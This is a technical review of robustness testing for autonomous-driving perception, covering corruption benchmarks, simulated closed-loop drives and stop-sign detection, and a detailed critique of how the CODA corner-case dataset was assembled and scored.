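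$$\text{CE}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3} (1 - \text{Acc}_{i,l})}{\sum_{l=1}^{3} (1 - \text{Acc}^{\text{baseline}}_{i,l})}$$

A value below 1 means fewer errors than the baseline. The second measure, the resilience rate, is the average accuracy under corruption divided by the clean accuracy, much like rPC.

Corruption error and resilience rate can rank models differently. Suppose the baseline scores 0.60 on clean data and 0.45 in fog, and a newer model scores 0.70 and 0.49. The newer model's corruption error is 0.51/0.55, or 0.93, so it is the better choice in fog. But its resilience rate is 0.70, against 0.75 for the baseline, so it has lost a larger share of its accuracy.

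Kong and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real models. Models with higher clean accuracy often had lower corruption errors, but their resilience rates were flat or lower. Several recent segmentation models with excellent clean scores were less robust than the older baseline. Models that divide space into small 3D cells were more robust than those that flatten the point cloud into an image. The last corruption switches the sensor to isolate the effect of the lidar, much as Wei and colleagues did by deleting beams from KITTI's recordings.

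### Simulated drives with one, two or three changes

A drop in AP doesn't show whether the car would have driven worse. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) measured driving directly. Its networks take a camera image and output steering and throttle, with no list of objects in between. The tests run in closed loop, meaning each command moves the simulated car and so affects the next image. A small steering error can then grow until the car leaves its lane.

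The simulator, VISTA, builds its images from recordings of real drives and adjusts the view to the simulated car's position. Mallak and Maalouf describe each test by five factors: place (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. Most networks trained on rural roads on dry summer days with cars, and the tests changed one, two or three of these factors. Each test had 100 episodes of 200 steps, at 30 steps per second, so an episode lasts less than seven seconds. An episode counts as a success if no event, such as a collision, stops it early.

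| Single change | Average fall in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |

These figures measure driving success, not detection, so they can't be compared with losses in AP. A network can stay in its lane while passing an animal it doesn't recognise, which may be why replacing cars with animals has so little effect. Rain that hides distant cars may also have no effect on seven seconds of lane keeping.

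Some other changes had far larger effects. Going from autumn to spring reduced performance by 84.6%. But the only autumn-trained network the paper describes learned from a single recorded drive, so this drop may reflect limited training data more than the change of season.

The effects of combined changes did not simply add up. Moving from rural day to urban night reduced performance by 28.6% on average, slightly less than either change alone. Changing both spring to summer and day to night reduced it by 81.0%, while the combination of urban roads, rain and animals reduced it by only 22.3%. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that a change between day and night often amplifies the effects of other changes, especially of season.

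The averages are weak evidence for this because they cover different networks. Only a network trained in spring can go from spring to summer, while the 31% for the change from day to night includes networks trained in summer. Results for a single network are more reliable. One network that used features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained image-and-text model, succeeded in 100% of episodes under its training conditions, 92.1% on rural roads at night, 60.6% in the city by day and 84.8% in the city at night. If the losses from night and from the city added, the last figure would be 52.7%.

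This network drove much better in the city at night than by day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting brings out useful edges. But VISTA works from recordings, so the day and night tests probably use different drives, and the daytime road may just have been harder. The network also scored 80.7% in the city in daytime rain, 20 points more than in dry weather, and it is hard to see why rain would help. If the roads do differ, the simulator hasn't fully isolated the conditions, and the 31% for rural to urban may depend on which city streets were recorded.

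The differences between networks are larger and more consistent. The table gives the average success rate by number of changed factors for a convolutional network (CNN), a vision transformer (ViT), and three versions of the ViT that use features from pretrained encoders. A ViT processes an image as a set of patches.

| Network | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
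| ViT | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| ViT with DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| ViT with CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
| ViT with BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

The CNN and the plain ViT both succeeded in every episode under their training conditions, and most of their decline came with the first change. The pretrained encoders' training data probably included cities, snow and darkness, as with DINOv2 on ACDC, so these conditions are less new to them. The best version, which uses BLIP-2, is impractically slow, at about 2.4 seconds per image compared with 17 milliseconds for the plain ViT. The plain ViT did worse on average with 16 frames than with one (49.2% against 57.2%).

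### Approaching a stop sign in fog and darkness

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested detection against braking distance. In the CARLA simulator, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. It needs about 25.5 metres to stop on a dry road, so five detectors, all trained on COCO, should have recognised the sign by the time the car is that far away. The team at NIST, the US standards institute, required an average confidence of at least 0.75 and used the spread between the detectors as a rough measure of uncertainty.

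The simulated scenes combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction in front of the sign, giving $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ scenarios. Fog and low sun had the greatest effect among the weather settings. The lowest sun setting was 10° below the horizon, so "low sun" includes night.

Obstruction mattered at least as much in the cases described in detail. When a parked ambulance partly covered the sign in clear weather, average confidence passed 0.75 only at about 13.5 metres, far too late to stop. Adding cloud, rain, fog and darkness reduced that distance to 11 to 12 metres. On a rainy night, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.5 metres and then fell to 0.55 before recovering, so a planner that had started to brake might have stopped braking.

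The test is lenient in rain because it keeps the required distance at its dry-road value. By the paper's formula, a car with a one-second reaction time needs 25.8 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt with a third of the grip. The spread between detectors can also mislead. On a real drive at 25 miles per hour, with a person standing in front of the sign, all five detectors agreed at the stopping distance because they had all missed the sign.

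That drive and another at 10 miles per hour are the only real-world checks, and both tested obstruction, not weather. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA's weather is greatly simplified and that its images lack the motion blur of real cameras. The ranking of fog and darkness above rain therefore applies to these conditions as CARLA simulates them.

### Separating robustness from general accuracy

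If artificial tests predicted real losses, developers could skip much of their winter test driving. A correlation between models' scores on artificial corruptions and their scores in real conditions isn't enough to show this, because a better model tends to score higher on everything. The two scores could rise together even if robustness to artificial corruptions were unrelated to robustness in real conditions.

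Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a correction. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the ordinary test set and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. They fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts the second from the first, using models with no special robustness training. The effective robustness of a model is the part that the curve doesn't predict:

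$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

If models with 90% accuracy on the ordinary test usually get 80% on the shifted one, a model that gets 90% and 83% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points. A model with 90% accuracy on the ordinary test that gets the usual 80% on the shifted one has none, even if it beats weaker models on both tests.

The researchers tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a second test set that some of them had earlier helped collect by repeating the original procedure. A model's accuracy on the original test set predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Many models had high effective robustness to artificial corruptions, but this correlated only weakly (0.24) with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Comparisons with the other natural shifts gave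 similar results.

Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped, but it did not always help. The best such models scored 1 to 2 points higher than predicted on ImageNetV2, while another, trained on 300 million images, scored slightly lower than predicted. These results are from 2020, before CLIP and similar models appeared. ImageNetV2 contains no deliberate changes of weather or light, so there was little reason to expect results on artificial fog to predict performance on it. Comparing artificial fog with real fog is a fairer test for driving.

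### Artificial and real weather on the same driving models

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for semantic segmentation. They tested many models trained on Cityscapes, first on Cityscapes images with the same 15 corruptions at the middle severity, then on ACDC's real fog, night, rain and snow. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that a model's score on the artificial corruptions exactly predicts its place relative to the others in real conditions.

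| Artificial condition | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All four | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers don't need to collect bad-weather images. The other rows don't support this for fog and night. Artificial frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the image, predicted scores in real fog better than artificial fog did. The poor result for night is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. None of the 15 corruptions imitates rain.

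These correlations also use raw scores, without the correction that Taori and colleagues recommend. The 0.76, and the 0.87 for snow, may partly reflect that good segmentation models do well in both tests. Correlations compare how models rank, not how many points they lose, so even a perfect one would not show whether a model that loses 10 points in artificial snow loses 5 or 30 in real snow.

The painting-trained detectors allow a small version of the corrected comparison. The detector with combined training and the ordinary one both score 30.0 on BDD100K's daytime images, so general accuracy can't explain a difference between them at night. Combined training raises the score by 41% under artificial corruption on Cityscapes, where their clean scores are also nearly equal, and by 5% on real roads at night.

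## How CODA was built

CODA mainly tests semantic shift, using images of dogs, strollers, traffic cones and other objects that driving datasets often leave unlabelled. Fog, darkness and a new lidar instead change how familiar objects appear to a sensor. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) presented the dataset in *CODA* at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV). They came from Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's automotive unit, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Sun Yat-sen University. They searched existing recordings of real roads rather than staging scenes or pasting objects into photographs.

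### Risk and novelty

An object has to meet two criteria to count as a corner case in CODA. The risk criterion requires that it blocks, or is about to block, a path the recording vehicle could take, which excludes trees and buildings beside the road. The novelty criterion requires that it belongs to none of the common classes or is an unusual instance of one. The common classes are pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle, which Li and colleagues took from SODA10M, a driving dataset that several of them had helped to make.

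A dog crossing in front of the car meets both the risk and novelty criteria, but a dog behind a garden fence does not meet the risk criterion. An ordinary car ahead is not novel, but an overturned truck is, because it is an unusual instance of a common class.

CODA defines novelty by one fixed list of labels, whereas Schmidt and colleagues define it relative to each model's training data. Buses, motorcycles, bicycles, traffic lights and traffic signs count as novel in CODA because SODA10M doesn't label them. BDD100K does, so a detector that uses it for training has been trained on thousands of examples of some classes that CODA treats as novel.

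### 1,500 images from three datasets

CODA has 5,937 boxes in 1,500 images. The last column below lists the four most frequent classes from each source, in order.

| Source | Images | Boxes | Boxes per image | Classes | Most frequent classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCE | 1,057 | 4,413 | 4.2 | 32 | Traffic cone, bollard, barrier, traffic sign |
| KITTI | 309 | 399 | 1.3 | 6 | Trailer, recreational vehicle, motorcycle, bus |
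| nuScenes | 134 | 1,125 | 8.4 | 17 | Traffic cone, barrier, traffic sign and dustbin (equal) |
| All | 1,500 | 5,937 | 4.0 | 34 | |

The ONCE images come from several Chinese cities and the KITTI images from Germany. Li and colleagues say the nuScenes images come from Singapore, although nuScenes also covers Boston.

More than 90% of the boxes belong to novel classes. Li and colleagues' full list of classes includes strollers, wheelchairs, suitcases, phone booths, concrete blocks and debris, and dogs are the only animals on it. Objects that are too hard to recognise or categorise go into a "misc" class.

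Some classes have only a few examples. Most of the boxes mark traffic equipment such as cones and barriers, which is common on real roads and tends to stand in rows. A detector could therefore raise its overall CODA score a lot by getting better at detecting cones, without getting any better at detecting animals such as dogs.

The weather is clear in 75% of the images, cloudy in 22% and rainy in 4%, and 9% show night scenes. That makes about 60 rainy images and 135 night images, compared with 1,000 and 1,006 in ACDC. CODA has no label for fog or snow. It therefore tests unusual objects far more than weather, and it has too few rainy images to measure their combined effect.

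Night scenes make up 9% of CODA, a smaller share than in ONCE, its main source. *One Million Scenes for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Niu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced ONCE, reports that 20% of the dataset's scenes are at night and 6% in rain. It lists no night or rain scenes for KITTI, another of CODA's sources, which explains part of the difference. But if CODA's images from ONCE and nuScenes had included night scenes at the same rate as those datasets, about 15% of CODA would be night scenes. The selection process probably favoured daylight, and a step described below may be one reason.

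### Why ONCE needed an automatic filter

KITTI and nuScenes already had labels for some uncommon objects. KITTI has a "misc" class, and Li and colleagues went through the boxes in that class by hand. Some of CODA's novel objects are therefore not new to every detector. nuScenes labels traffic cones and barriers, so a detector trained on all of its classes has learned to find both.

ONCE was much harder to search. It has a million scenes from 144 hours of driving, each with one lidar scan and seven camera images. Annotators had labelled only 16,000 of them, and had marked only cars, buses, trucks, pedestrians and cyclists. Mao and colleagues estimate that a skilled worker can label 100 to 200 frames a day, so labelling all of ONCE would take one worker 5,000 to 10,000 working days.

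Li and colleagues wrote a program called COPG (corner-case proposal generation) to propose likely corner cases. It takes a lidar scan and a camera image of the same scene and returns boxes in the image. The scene needs no labels, although two of COPG's models were trained on labelled data from elsewhere.

### From lidar points to separate objects

COPG first removes the ground, because the road surface would otherwise connect everything standing on it. It finds the ground with RANSAC, which repeatedly fits a surface to a few randomly chosen points and keeps the surface that has the most other points close to it. Deleting the points near this surface also removes small things on the road, such as tin cans and twigs, which Li and colleagues wanted to ignore.

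The next step groups the remaining points into objects. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss (2016), in *Fast Range Image-Based Segmentation of Sparse 3D Laser Scans for Online Operation*, developed the method for mobile robots. It arranges the scan as a range image, where each row is a laser beam, each column is a horizontal direction, and each pixel holds a distance. The program starts from one pixel, compares it with its neighbours above, below, left and right, and adds those that seem to lie on the same object. It then repeats the comparison from each added pixel. When no more neighbours qualify, it starts a new object.

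To decide whether two neighbouring readings lie on the same object, the program draws a line between the two points and measures the angle $\beta$ at which it meets the longer laser beam. If the readings are $d_1$ and $d_2$, with $d_1$ the longer, and the beams are an angle $\alpha$ apart, then

$$\beta = \operatorname{atan2}(d_2 \sin\alpha,\; d_1 - d_2\cos\alpha)$$

On a surface facing the lidar, the two distances are nearly equal, so $\beta$ is close to 90°. If one beam hits a pedestrian and the next hits a wall far behind, the line between the two points runs almost along the beam, so $\beta$ is close to zero. CODA treats the points as one object if $\beta$ is more than 8°.

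The lidar used for ONCE has 40 beams and records about 70,000 points per scan, so neighbouring readings in a row are about 0.2° apart. For distances of 10 and 9.9 metres,

$$\beta = \operatorname{atan2}(0.0346,\; 0.1001) \approx 19°$$

and the points belong to one object. For distances of 10 and 8 metres,

$$\beta = \operatorname{atan2}(0.0279,\; 2.0000) \approx 0.8°$$

and they belong to two.

The rule tolerates larger gaps at greater distances. It separates two neighbouring readings in the same row if their distances differ by more than about 24 centimetres at 10 metres, or about 97 centimetres at 40 metres. At 40 metres, it would therefore group a stroller with a parked van 90 centimetres behind it. A later step in COPG removes vehicles that a detector has recognised, and it could remove the stroller along with the van.

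The rule can also make the opposite error and split a long surface seen at a shallow angle into several pieces. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss give the example of a wall nearly parallel to the beam. The side of a long truck three metres to the left of the lidar would start to break up about 21 metres ahead. They used a threshold of 10°, which worked best on 30 scans they had labelled by hand.

The method is fast enough for a dataset of this size. It processed 116 scans per second from a 64-beam lidar on one core of a laptop processor. At that rate, a million scans would take about two and a half hours.

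### Removing background and familiar objects

COPG then projects each group of points into the camera image and draws a box around it, leaving out groups that have too few points or lie more than 50 metres away. Most of the remaining boxes mark trees, buildings, parked cars and other things that don't meet CODA's criteria.

To remove the background, COPG runs the segmentation network DeepLabv3+, trained on Cityscapes. It discards a box if more than 45% of its area consists of road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, vegetation, terrain or sky. This only approximates the risk criterion, because COPG never calculates where the vehicle could drive, so it would keep a box around a trailer parked beside the road.

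This step can discard objects that COPG was meant to find, because DeepLabv3+ has no class for unknown objects. If it labels a concrete block "wall" or a bollard "pole", COPG discards the object. The Cityscapes-trained network also did badly on ACDC's night images, so this step may have discarded more real objects at night and contributed to CODA's shortage of night scenes.

To remove familiar objects, COPG runs a Cascade R-CNN detector that looks for the common classes. Li and colleagues trained it on a private dataset of millions of scenes similar to ONCE. COPG discards any proposed box that has an IoU above 0.25 with a detected object. Using a detector instead of human labels keeps some unusual cars and cyclists as possible corner cases, because the detector misses them, while human annotators would have labeled them as ordinary cars or cyclists.

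### Selection and labelling by hand

About 10% of the ONCE scenes, or roughly 100,000, still had at least one proposal. People checked these scenes and kept 1,057.

About 0.1% of the scenes in ONCE passed both the COPG filter and the human check. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that corner cases are rare on real roads, but they did not estimate how many were in the 900,000 scenes that COPG rejected. One scene in a thousand seems low for a category that includes cones and bollards.

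CLIP, which links images to text, assigned an initial class to each object in the chosen images. Annotators then corrected the classes and adjusted the boxes, which were often inaccurate after projection from lidar to camera. They also deleted false proposals and added boxes for corner cases that COPG had missed. Two other annotators checked each person's work.

### How much of the work COPG did

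To test each COPG setting, Li and colleagues changed one at a time and compared the resulting proposals with the final human labels on the 1,057 ONCE images. The table combines results from their supplement.

| Settings | Proposals | Images with a proposal | AP | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As chosen | 1,522 | 1,040 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Angle threshold 4° instead of 8° | 1,039 | 763 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Angle threshold 16° | 1,652 | 965 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
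| Maximum distance 25 m instead of 50 m | 1,336 | 935 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Maximum distance 100 m | 1,548 | 1,040 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Background limit 15% instead of 45% | 412 | 308 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Background limit 75% | 2,315 | 1,056 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| Overlap limit with detected objects 0 instead of 0.25 | 834 | 643 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Overlap limit with detected objects 0.50 | 1,660 | 1,041 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

These images contain 4,413 final boxes, but COPG proposed only 1,522. Even if every proposal was correct, people had to add the other 2,891, about two thirds of the total. COPG was mainly useful for finding promising scenes, and people found most of the objects in them.

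COPG's low AR of 5.1 matters little here because its job is to find scenes for annotators to label. A box that covers only part of a stroller counts as a miss in the score but still leads an annotator to the right scene. If COPG finds only one cone in a row of ten, the scene still reaches an annotator, who can label the other nine.

The background limit has the largest effect. At 15%, COPG finds candidates in only 308 of the 1,057 images. At 75%, it finds them in all but one, and AR rises to 6.1, but it also makes 50% more proposals. The angle threshold works best near the chosen value. A threshold of 4° probably merges too many objects with their surroundings, and a threshold of 16° splits some objects into pieces too small to keep. Changing the minimum number of points per group within the range of 5 to 20 makes almost no difference.

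In the main text of the CODA paper, Li and colleagues write that raising the thresholds for background removal and common-class suppression leaves fewer scenes to check. This is backwards, because their own tables show that higher thresholds let more proposals through. Lowering the thresholds makes the filtering stricter and reduces the number of scenes.

These experiments include only scenes that had already passed the filter and a human check, so they can't show which settings were best for searching all of ONCE. A background limit of 30% would have lost about 40% of the scenes in which COPG found something (614 images instead of 1,040), but the experiments don't show how many hours of checking it would have saved, or what looser settings would have found among the rejected scenes. Similarly, raising the distance limit to 100 metres adds no images, but an image whose only corner case was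 80 metres away had little chance of being in the test.

Li and colleagues selected the 1,057 images from those with proposals, but 17 of them have none under the chosen settings. The settings may have changed slightly between the selection and these experiments.

### COPG as a detector on KITTI

Li and colleagues did not use COPG to choose the KITTI images, so these images allow a fairer test of what it can find. They compared COPG with Faster R-CNN and two anomaly detectors. Memory-based OOD compares the features of each candidate region with stored features of familiar objects and backgrounds. Synthesize then Compare generates a new image from a segmentation of the scene and looks for differences from the original. The table gives recall at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 for medium and large objects. Large objects, as defined by COCO, have an area of more than 96 by 96 pixels.

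| Method | Large, 0.5 | Large, 0.3 | Medium, 0.5 | Medium, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPG | 44.9 | 63.9 | 23.8 | 39.6 |
| Synthesize then Compare | 17.7 | 33.3 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| Memory-based OOD | 21.8 | 39.5 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 8.3 | 28.8 | 6.7 | 26.4 |

COPG finds 44.9% of large objects at the 0.5 threshold, compared with 8.3% for Faster R-CNN. But COPG uses both lidar and the camera, while the other three methods use only the camera. Lidar detects a solid object on the road whether or not a network has a class for it. The comparison therefore supports using lidar to find unfamiliar objects, but it doesn't show that COPG would beat another method that used the same data.

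KITTI's unusual objects also suit COPG because many are trailers and recreational vehicles, which return many lidar points and stand well above the ground. There are only 399 of them, and none is small. False boxes don't lower recall, and the AP of 2.0 on ONCE suggests that COPG draws many boxes that match no labelled object closely. Even at the lenient threshold of 0.3, COPG misses more than a third of the large objects.

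### From 1,500 to about 10,000 images

While the paper was under review, the team added 8,711 images with more than 28,000 new corner cases. Later papers give a total of 9,768 images instead of the 10,211 one would expect from adding 1,500 and 8,711. CODA's *Data Usage* page explains the difference. The original 1,500 images are now called CODA Base, and a second set, CODA2022, combines the new images with the 1,057 from ONCE:

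$$1{,}057 + 8{,}711 = 9{,}768$$

Only CODA Base includes the 443 images from KITTI and nuScenes. For licensing reasons, the project distributes only the annotations for these images, so users have to get the images from the original datasets. The project's home page, CODA (2021), gives the size as about 10,000 scenes, which fits either total.

CODA2022 has 80,180 boxes in 43 classes, but most of the boxes don't mark corner cases. Annotators labelled every object of the common classes, including ordinary cars, but labelled objects of novel classes only if they obstructed the road or might do so. The 4,413 original ONCE boxes and the 28,000 new ones together mark about 32,000 corner cases, or 40% of all boxes. Each box has a field that records whether it marks a corner case. The bus moved from the novel classes in CODA Base to the common classes in CODA2022, so the two datasets' scores for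 common and novel objects cover slightly different classes.

The team split CODA2022 into validation and test halves of 4,884 images each and used it for a competition at ECCV 2022. The validation half has 29 of the 43 classes and the test half has all 43, to imitate how a vehicle meets new kinds of object after its release. The team published the test labels in February 2024, so the training data of later models may include them.

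The new images required a different method because most come from SODA10M, which has no lidar. Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023) report in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* that the team used FILIP, another model that links images to text, to suggest labels, which people then checked. The results of the COPG experiments therefore don't carry over to most of CODA2022.

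It is unclear how many ONCE images are in the validation half. Bogdoll and colleagues find 717, which together with 4,167 SODA10M images make up the half's total of 4,884. But CODA's download page places the original ONCE images in that half, and there are 1,057 of those.

Work on vision-language models splits the same images differently. *RAC3* (2024) reports that CODA-LM, which adds text to CODA2022, has 4,884 images for training, 4,384 for validation and 500 for testing. Judging by these counts, CODA's old validation half appears to have become the training set, and its old test half appears to have been divided between the other two. A paper that mentions the CODA validation set could therefore mean 1,500, 4,884 or 4,384 images. *AppleVLM* (2026) uses all 9,768 CODA-LM images to train part of a driving model.

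### Which objects the selection favours

COPG could propose a common-class object in ONCE only if the private Cascade R-CNN had missed it or boxed it badly. Annotators later added some objects that COPG hadn't proposed, but much of this part of CODA probably consists of cars, cyclists and pedestrians that a detector trained on millions of scenes had failed on. Other detectors of similar design are likely to fail on them too. These detectors' low scores partly result from how Li and colleagues chose the images, and don't measure how often detectors fail on ordinary roads.

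The filter also removes some of the novel objects that detectors would have found most easily. The private detector detects only common classes, so COPG normally doesn't discard a traffic cone, however easy the cone is to see. But if the detector labels a trailer as a truck, COPG discards the trailer, which a class-agnostic score would have counted as found. Trailers are the most frequent class in the KITTI images, which didn't go through the filter, but are not among the four most frequent in ONCE. The filter may explain this difference, although German and Chinese traffic also differ. Detectors also score lower on the ONCE images than on CODA Base as a whole.

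COPG searches for objects only up to 50 metres away, but a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 83 metres to stop on a dry road, assuming a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s². Annotators could label more distant objects, but only in images that COPG had already selected because of something closer. Few images in the ONCE part are therefore likely to show a motorway obstacle at the distance where a car would have to start braking.

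Flat and thin objects are also likely to be missing, because removing the ground deletes anything that barely rises above the road, and an open manhole doesn't rise above it at all. *OpenAD* (2024), a later benchmark for 3D detection, avoids this problem by using a multimodal language model to search the images of five driving datasets for unusual scenes. People then check the results and draw boxes in the images, and lidar points are used only afterwards, to turn those into 3D boxes. But existing models of this kind had difficulty identifying open manholes and fallen wires on the road, so an image search can miss some of the same hazards.

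It is also uncertain how strictly the annotators applied the risk criterion. Bogdoll and colleagues mapped the positions of the boxes in the images and found that, in most parts of CODA, most boxes are at the side of the road and have little to do with the vehicle's path. The SODA10M images are an exception, with more objects near the centre, which the researchers attribute to crowdsourced recording. A bollard at the kerb can still block a car that turns, for example, into a driveway, but a detector that misses the bollard hasn't necessarily missed something the car would have hit.

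## What detectors score on CODA, and what the score means

The best detector in the CODA paper reached an average recall (AR) of 12.8 on the original 1,500 images, compared with 40.4 on ordinary images from its own dataset. Unfamiliar objects explain part of this drop, and the rest comes from how the team chose the images, how those images differ from the training data, and how the score works.

### Four scores for each detector

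Li and colleagues tested detectors trained on SODA10M, BDD100K or Waymo, without further training on CODA. Six of the designs are closed-world. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each one, while RetinaNet does both in one step across the whole image. Deformable DETR and Sparse R-CNN refine a fixed set of learned guesses. The sixth design is Cascade R-CNN with a newer encoder, the Swin transformer.

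Each detector gets up to four scores:

- **ORIGIN.** The score on ordinary images from the detector's own dataset.
- **COMMON.** The score on corner cases that belong to SODA10M's six classes. All vehicles count as one class, so the detector only has to tell pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles apart.
- **NOVEL.** The score on corner cases from every other class. The exact name doesn't matter, but only boxes with a non-common class name count.
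- **CORNER.** The score on all corner cases together, class-agnostic, with every box counted. This is the main score.

The three training sets have different classes, so the team assigned each class to a group. For a detector trained on BDD100K, the pedestrian, rider, car, truck and train classes count as COMMON, and the other classes, such as traffic sign, count as NOVEL. If the detector boxes a cone as "traffic sign", it gets credit under both NOVEL and CORNER, but if it boxes the cone as "car", it gets credit only under CORNER. Detectors trained on SODA10M have no NOVEL score because they can output only common classes.

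Waymo puts all vehicles in one class, so Li and colleagues count "vehicle" boxes from Waymo-trained detectors as both COMMON and NOVEL. A Waymo-trained detector that labels a concrete block "vehicle" therefore gets NOVEL credit, but a BDD100K-trained detector that labels it "truck" does not. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the Waymo-trained detectors.

### Why the score ignores false boxes

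CODA's original annotations mark only the corner cases, about four per image, and leave ordinary cars and pedestrians without boxes. Suppose an image shows ten objects and the annotators marked four. A detector that finds all ten has 100% recall but only 40% precision, because its six correct boxes on ordinary objects count as false positives. Average precision (AP) would lower a detector's score for correctly finding ordinary objects, so Li and colleagues use average recall (AR).

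The cost is that CODA's main score says almost nothing about false alarms.

### What 12.8 measures

The table gives AR for eight of the detectors, including ORE, an open-world one.

| Detector | Trained on | ORIGIN | CORNER | COMMON | NOVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN | BDD100K | 41.4 | 10.4 | 25.7 | 6.9 |
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 28.7 | – |
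| Faster R-CNN | SODA10M | 46.9 | 6.8 | 23.9 | – |
| Cascade R-CNN | SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 27.2 | – |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7 | 8.3 | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | Waymo | 47.7 | 8.4 | 24.5 | 6.7 |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8 | 10.1 | 29.5 | 7.6 |

The 30% to 50% loss that Li and colleagues describe is in percentage points. Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M falls from 51.6 to 8.3, a loss of 43.3 points, or 84% of its original score. The relative drop ranges from 68% to 89% for the six closed-world designs on the three training sets.

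RetinaNet's AR of 12.8 is its recall averaged over several overlap thresholds, most of them strict, so it isn't simply the percentage of objects the detector found. At the most lenient threshold, 0.5, RetinaNet finds 23.2% of the corner cases, and at 0.75 it finds 11.9%. Part of the low score therefore comes from badly fitting boxes, but even at 0.5 the detector misses more than three quarters of the objects.

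The same detector's AR also drops sharply as objects get smaller, from 21.0 for large objects to 8.3 for medium ones and 4.1 for small ones. Under the COCO rules, a small object covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, and a distant cone can easily be that small.

### Unlabelled classes, hard examples and unfamiliar streets

As a rough estimate, missing labels account for a little under half of the drop from ORIGIN to CORNER. Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M loses 24.4 points from ORIGIN to COMMON, though it has trained on every class in COMMON. It loses another 18.9 from COMMON to CORNER, where more than 90% of the objects belong to classes that SODA10M doesn't label.

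The division is only approximate because COMMON gives pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles equal weight, while CORNER pools all objects, so cones and barriers dominate it. COMMON also covers fewer than 600 objects. Every detector's COMMON score for small objects is a multiple of 10, which is what a single object tested at ten thresholds would produce.

A detector can locate an object it has no label for but assign it the wrong class. Common-class objects make up less than a tenth of the boxes, so with a recall of about 27 they can contribute only about 2.7 points to Cascade R-CNN's CORNER score of 8.3. The other 5 or 6 points must come mostly from objects the detector has no label for and boxed as cars, pedestrians or another common class.

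The 24.4 points lost on familiar classes could come from streets and cameras that look different from those in the training images, or from the choice of hard examples. If appearance were the main cause, detectors trained on Chinese images should do best on ONCE, which is also Chinese. The six designs average 29.1 on ONCE's COMMON objects when trained on SODA10M, which comes from China, and 29.6 when trained on BDD100K, which comes from the United States. This suggests that unfamiliar streets matter less than the selection of objects that another detector had missed. The comparison isn't conclusive, because BDD100K has many times more labelled training images than SODA10M's 5,000, which may offset its disadvantage from location.

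The missing control is a score on randomly chosen cars, cyclists and pedestrians from the same ONCE recordings. Its difference from ORIGIN would measure the effect of changing the streets, camera and labelling, and its difference from COMMON would measure the effect of selecting difficult objects.

Detectors trained on BDD100K have the highest average CORNER score, at 10.4, compared with 8.1 for SODA10M and 7.4 for Waymo. Li and colleagues attribute this to BDD100K's larger number of classes. Some of those classes, such as traffic signs, are common among CODA's novel objects, so part of the advantage comes from detecting objects they were trained on. The headline score of 12.8 therefore overstates how well a detector finds objects it has no label for.

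### Why RetinaNet comes first

RetinaNet has the highest CORNER score both among the detectors trained on BDD100K and among those trained on SODA10M. The SODA10M version draws an average of 86 boxes per image, compared with 21 for Cascade R-CNN. With AR, the extra boxes can raise the score with almost no penalty.

When Li and colleagues allowed only the ten most confident boxes per image, RetinaNet's advantage over Cascade R-CNN disappeared. RetinaNet's recall fell from 11.9 to 5.4, and Cascade R-CNN's from 8.3 to 5.5. Most of RetinaNet's extra detections were therefore low-confidence boxes, which the later stages of a driving system would probably discard.

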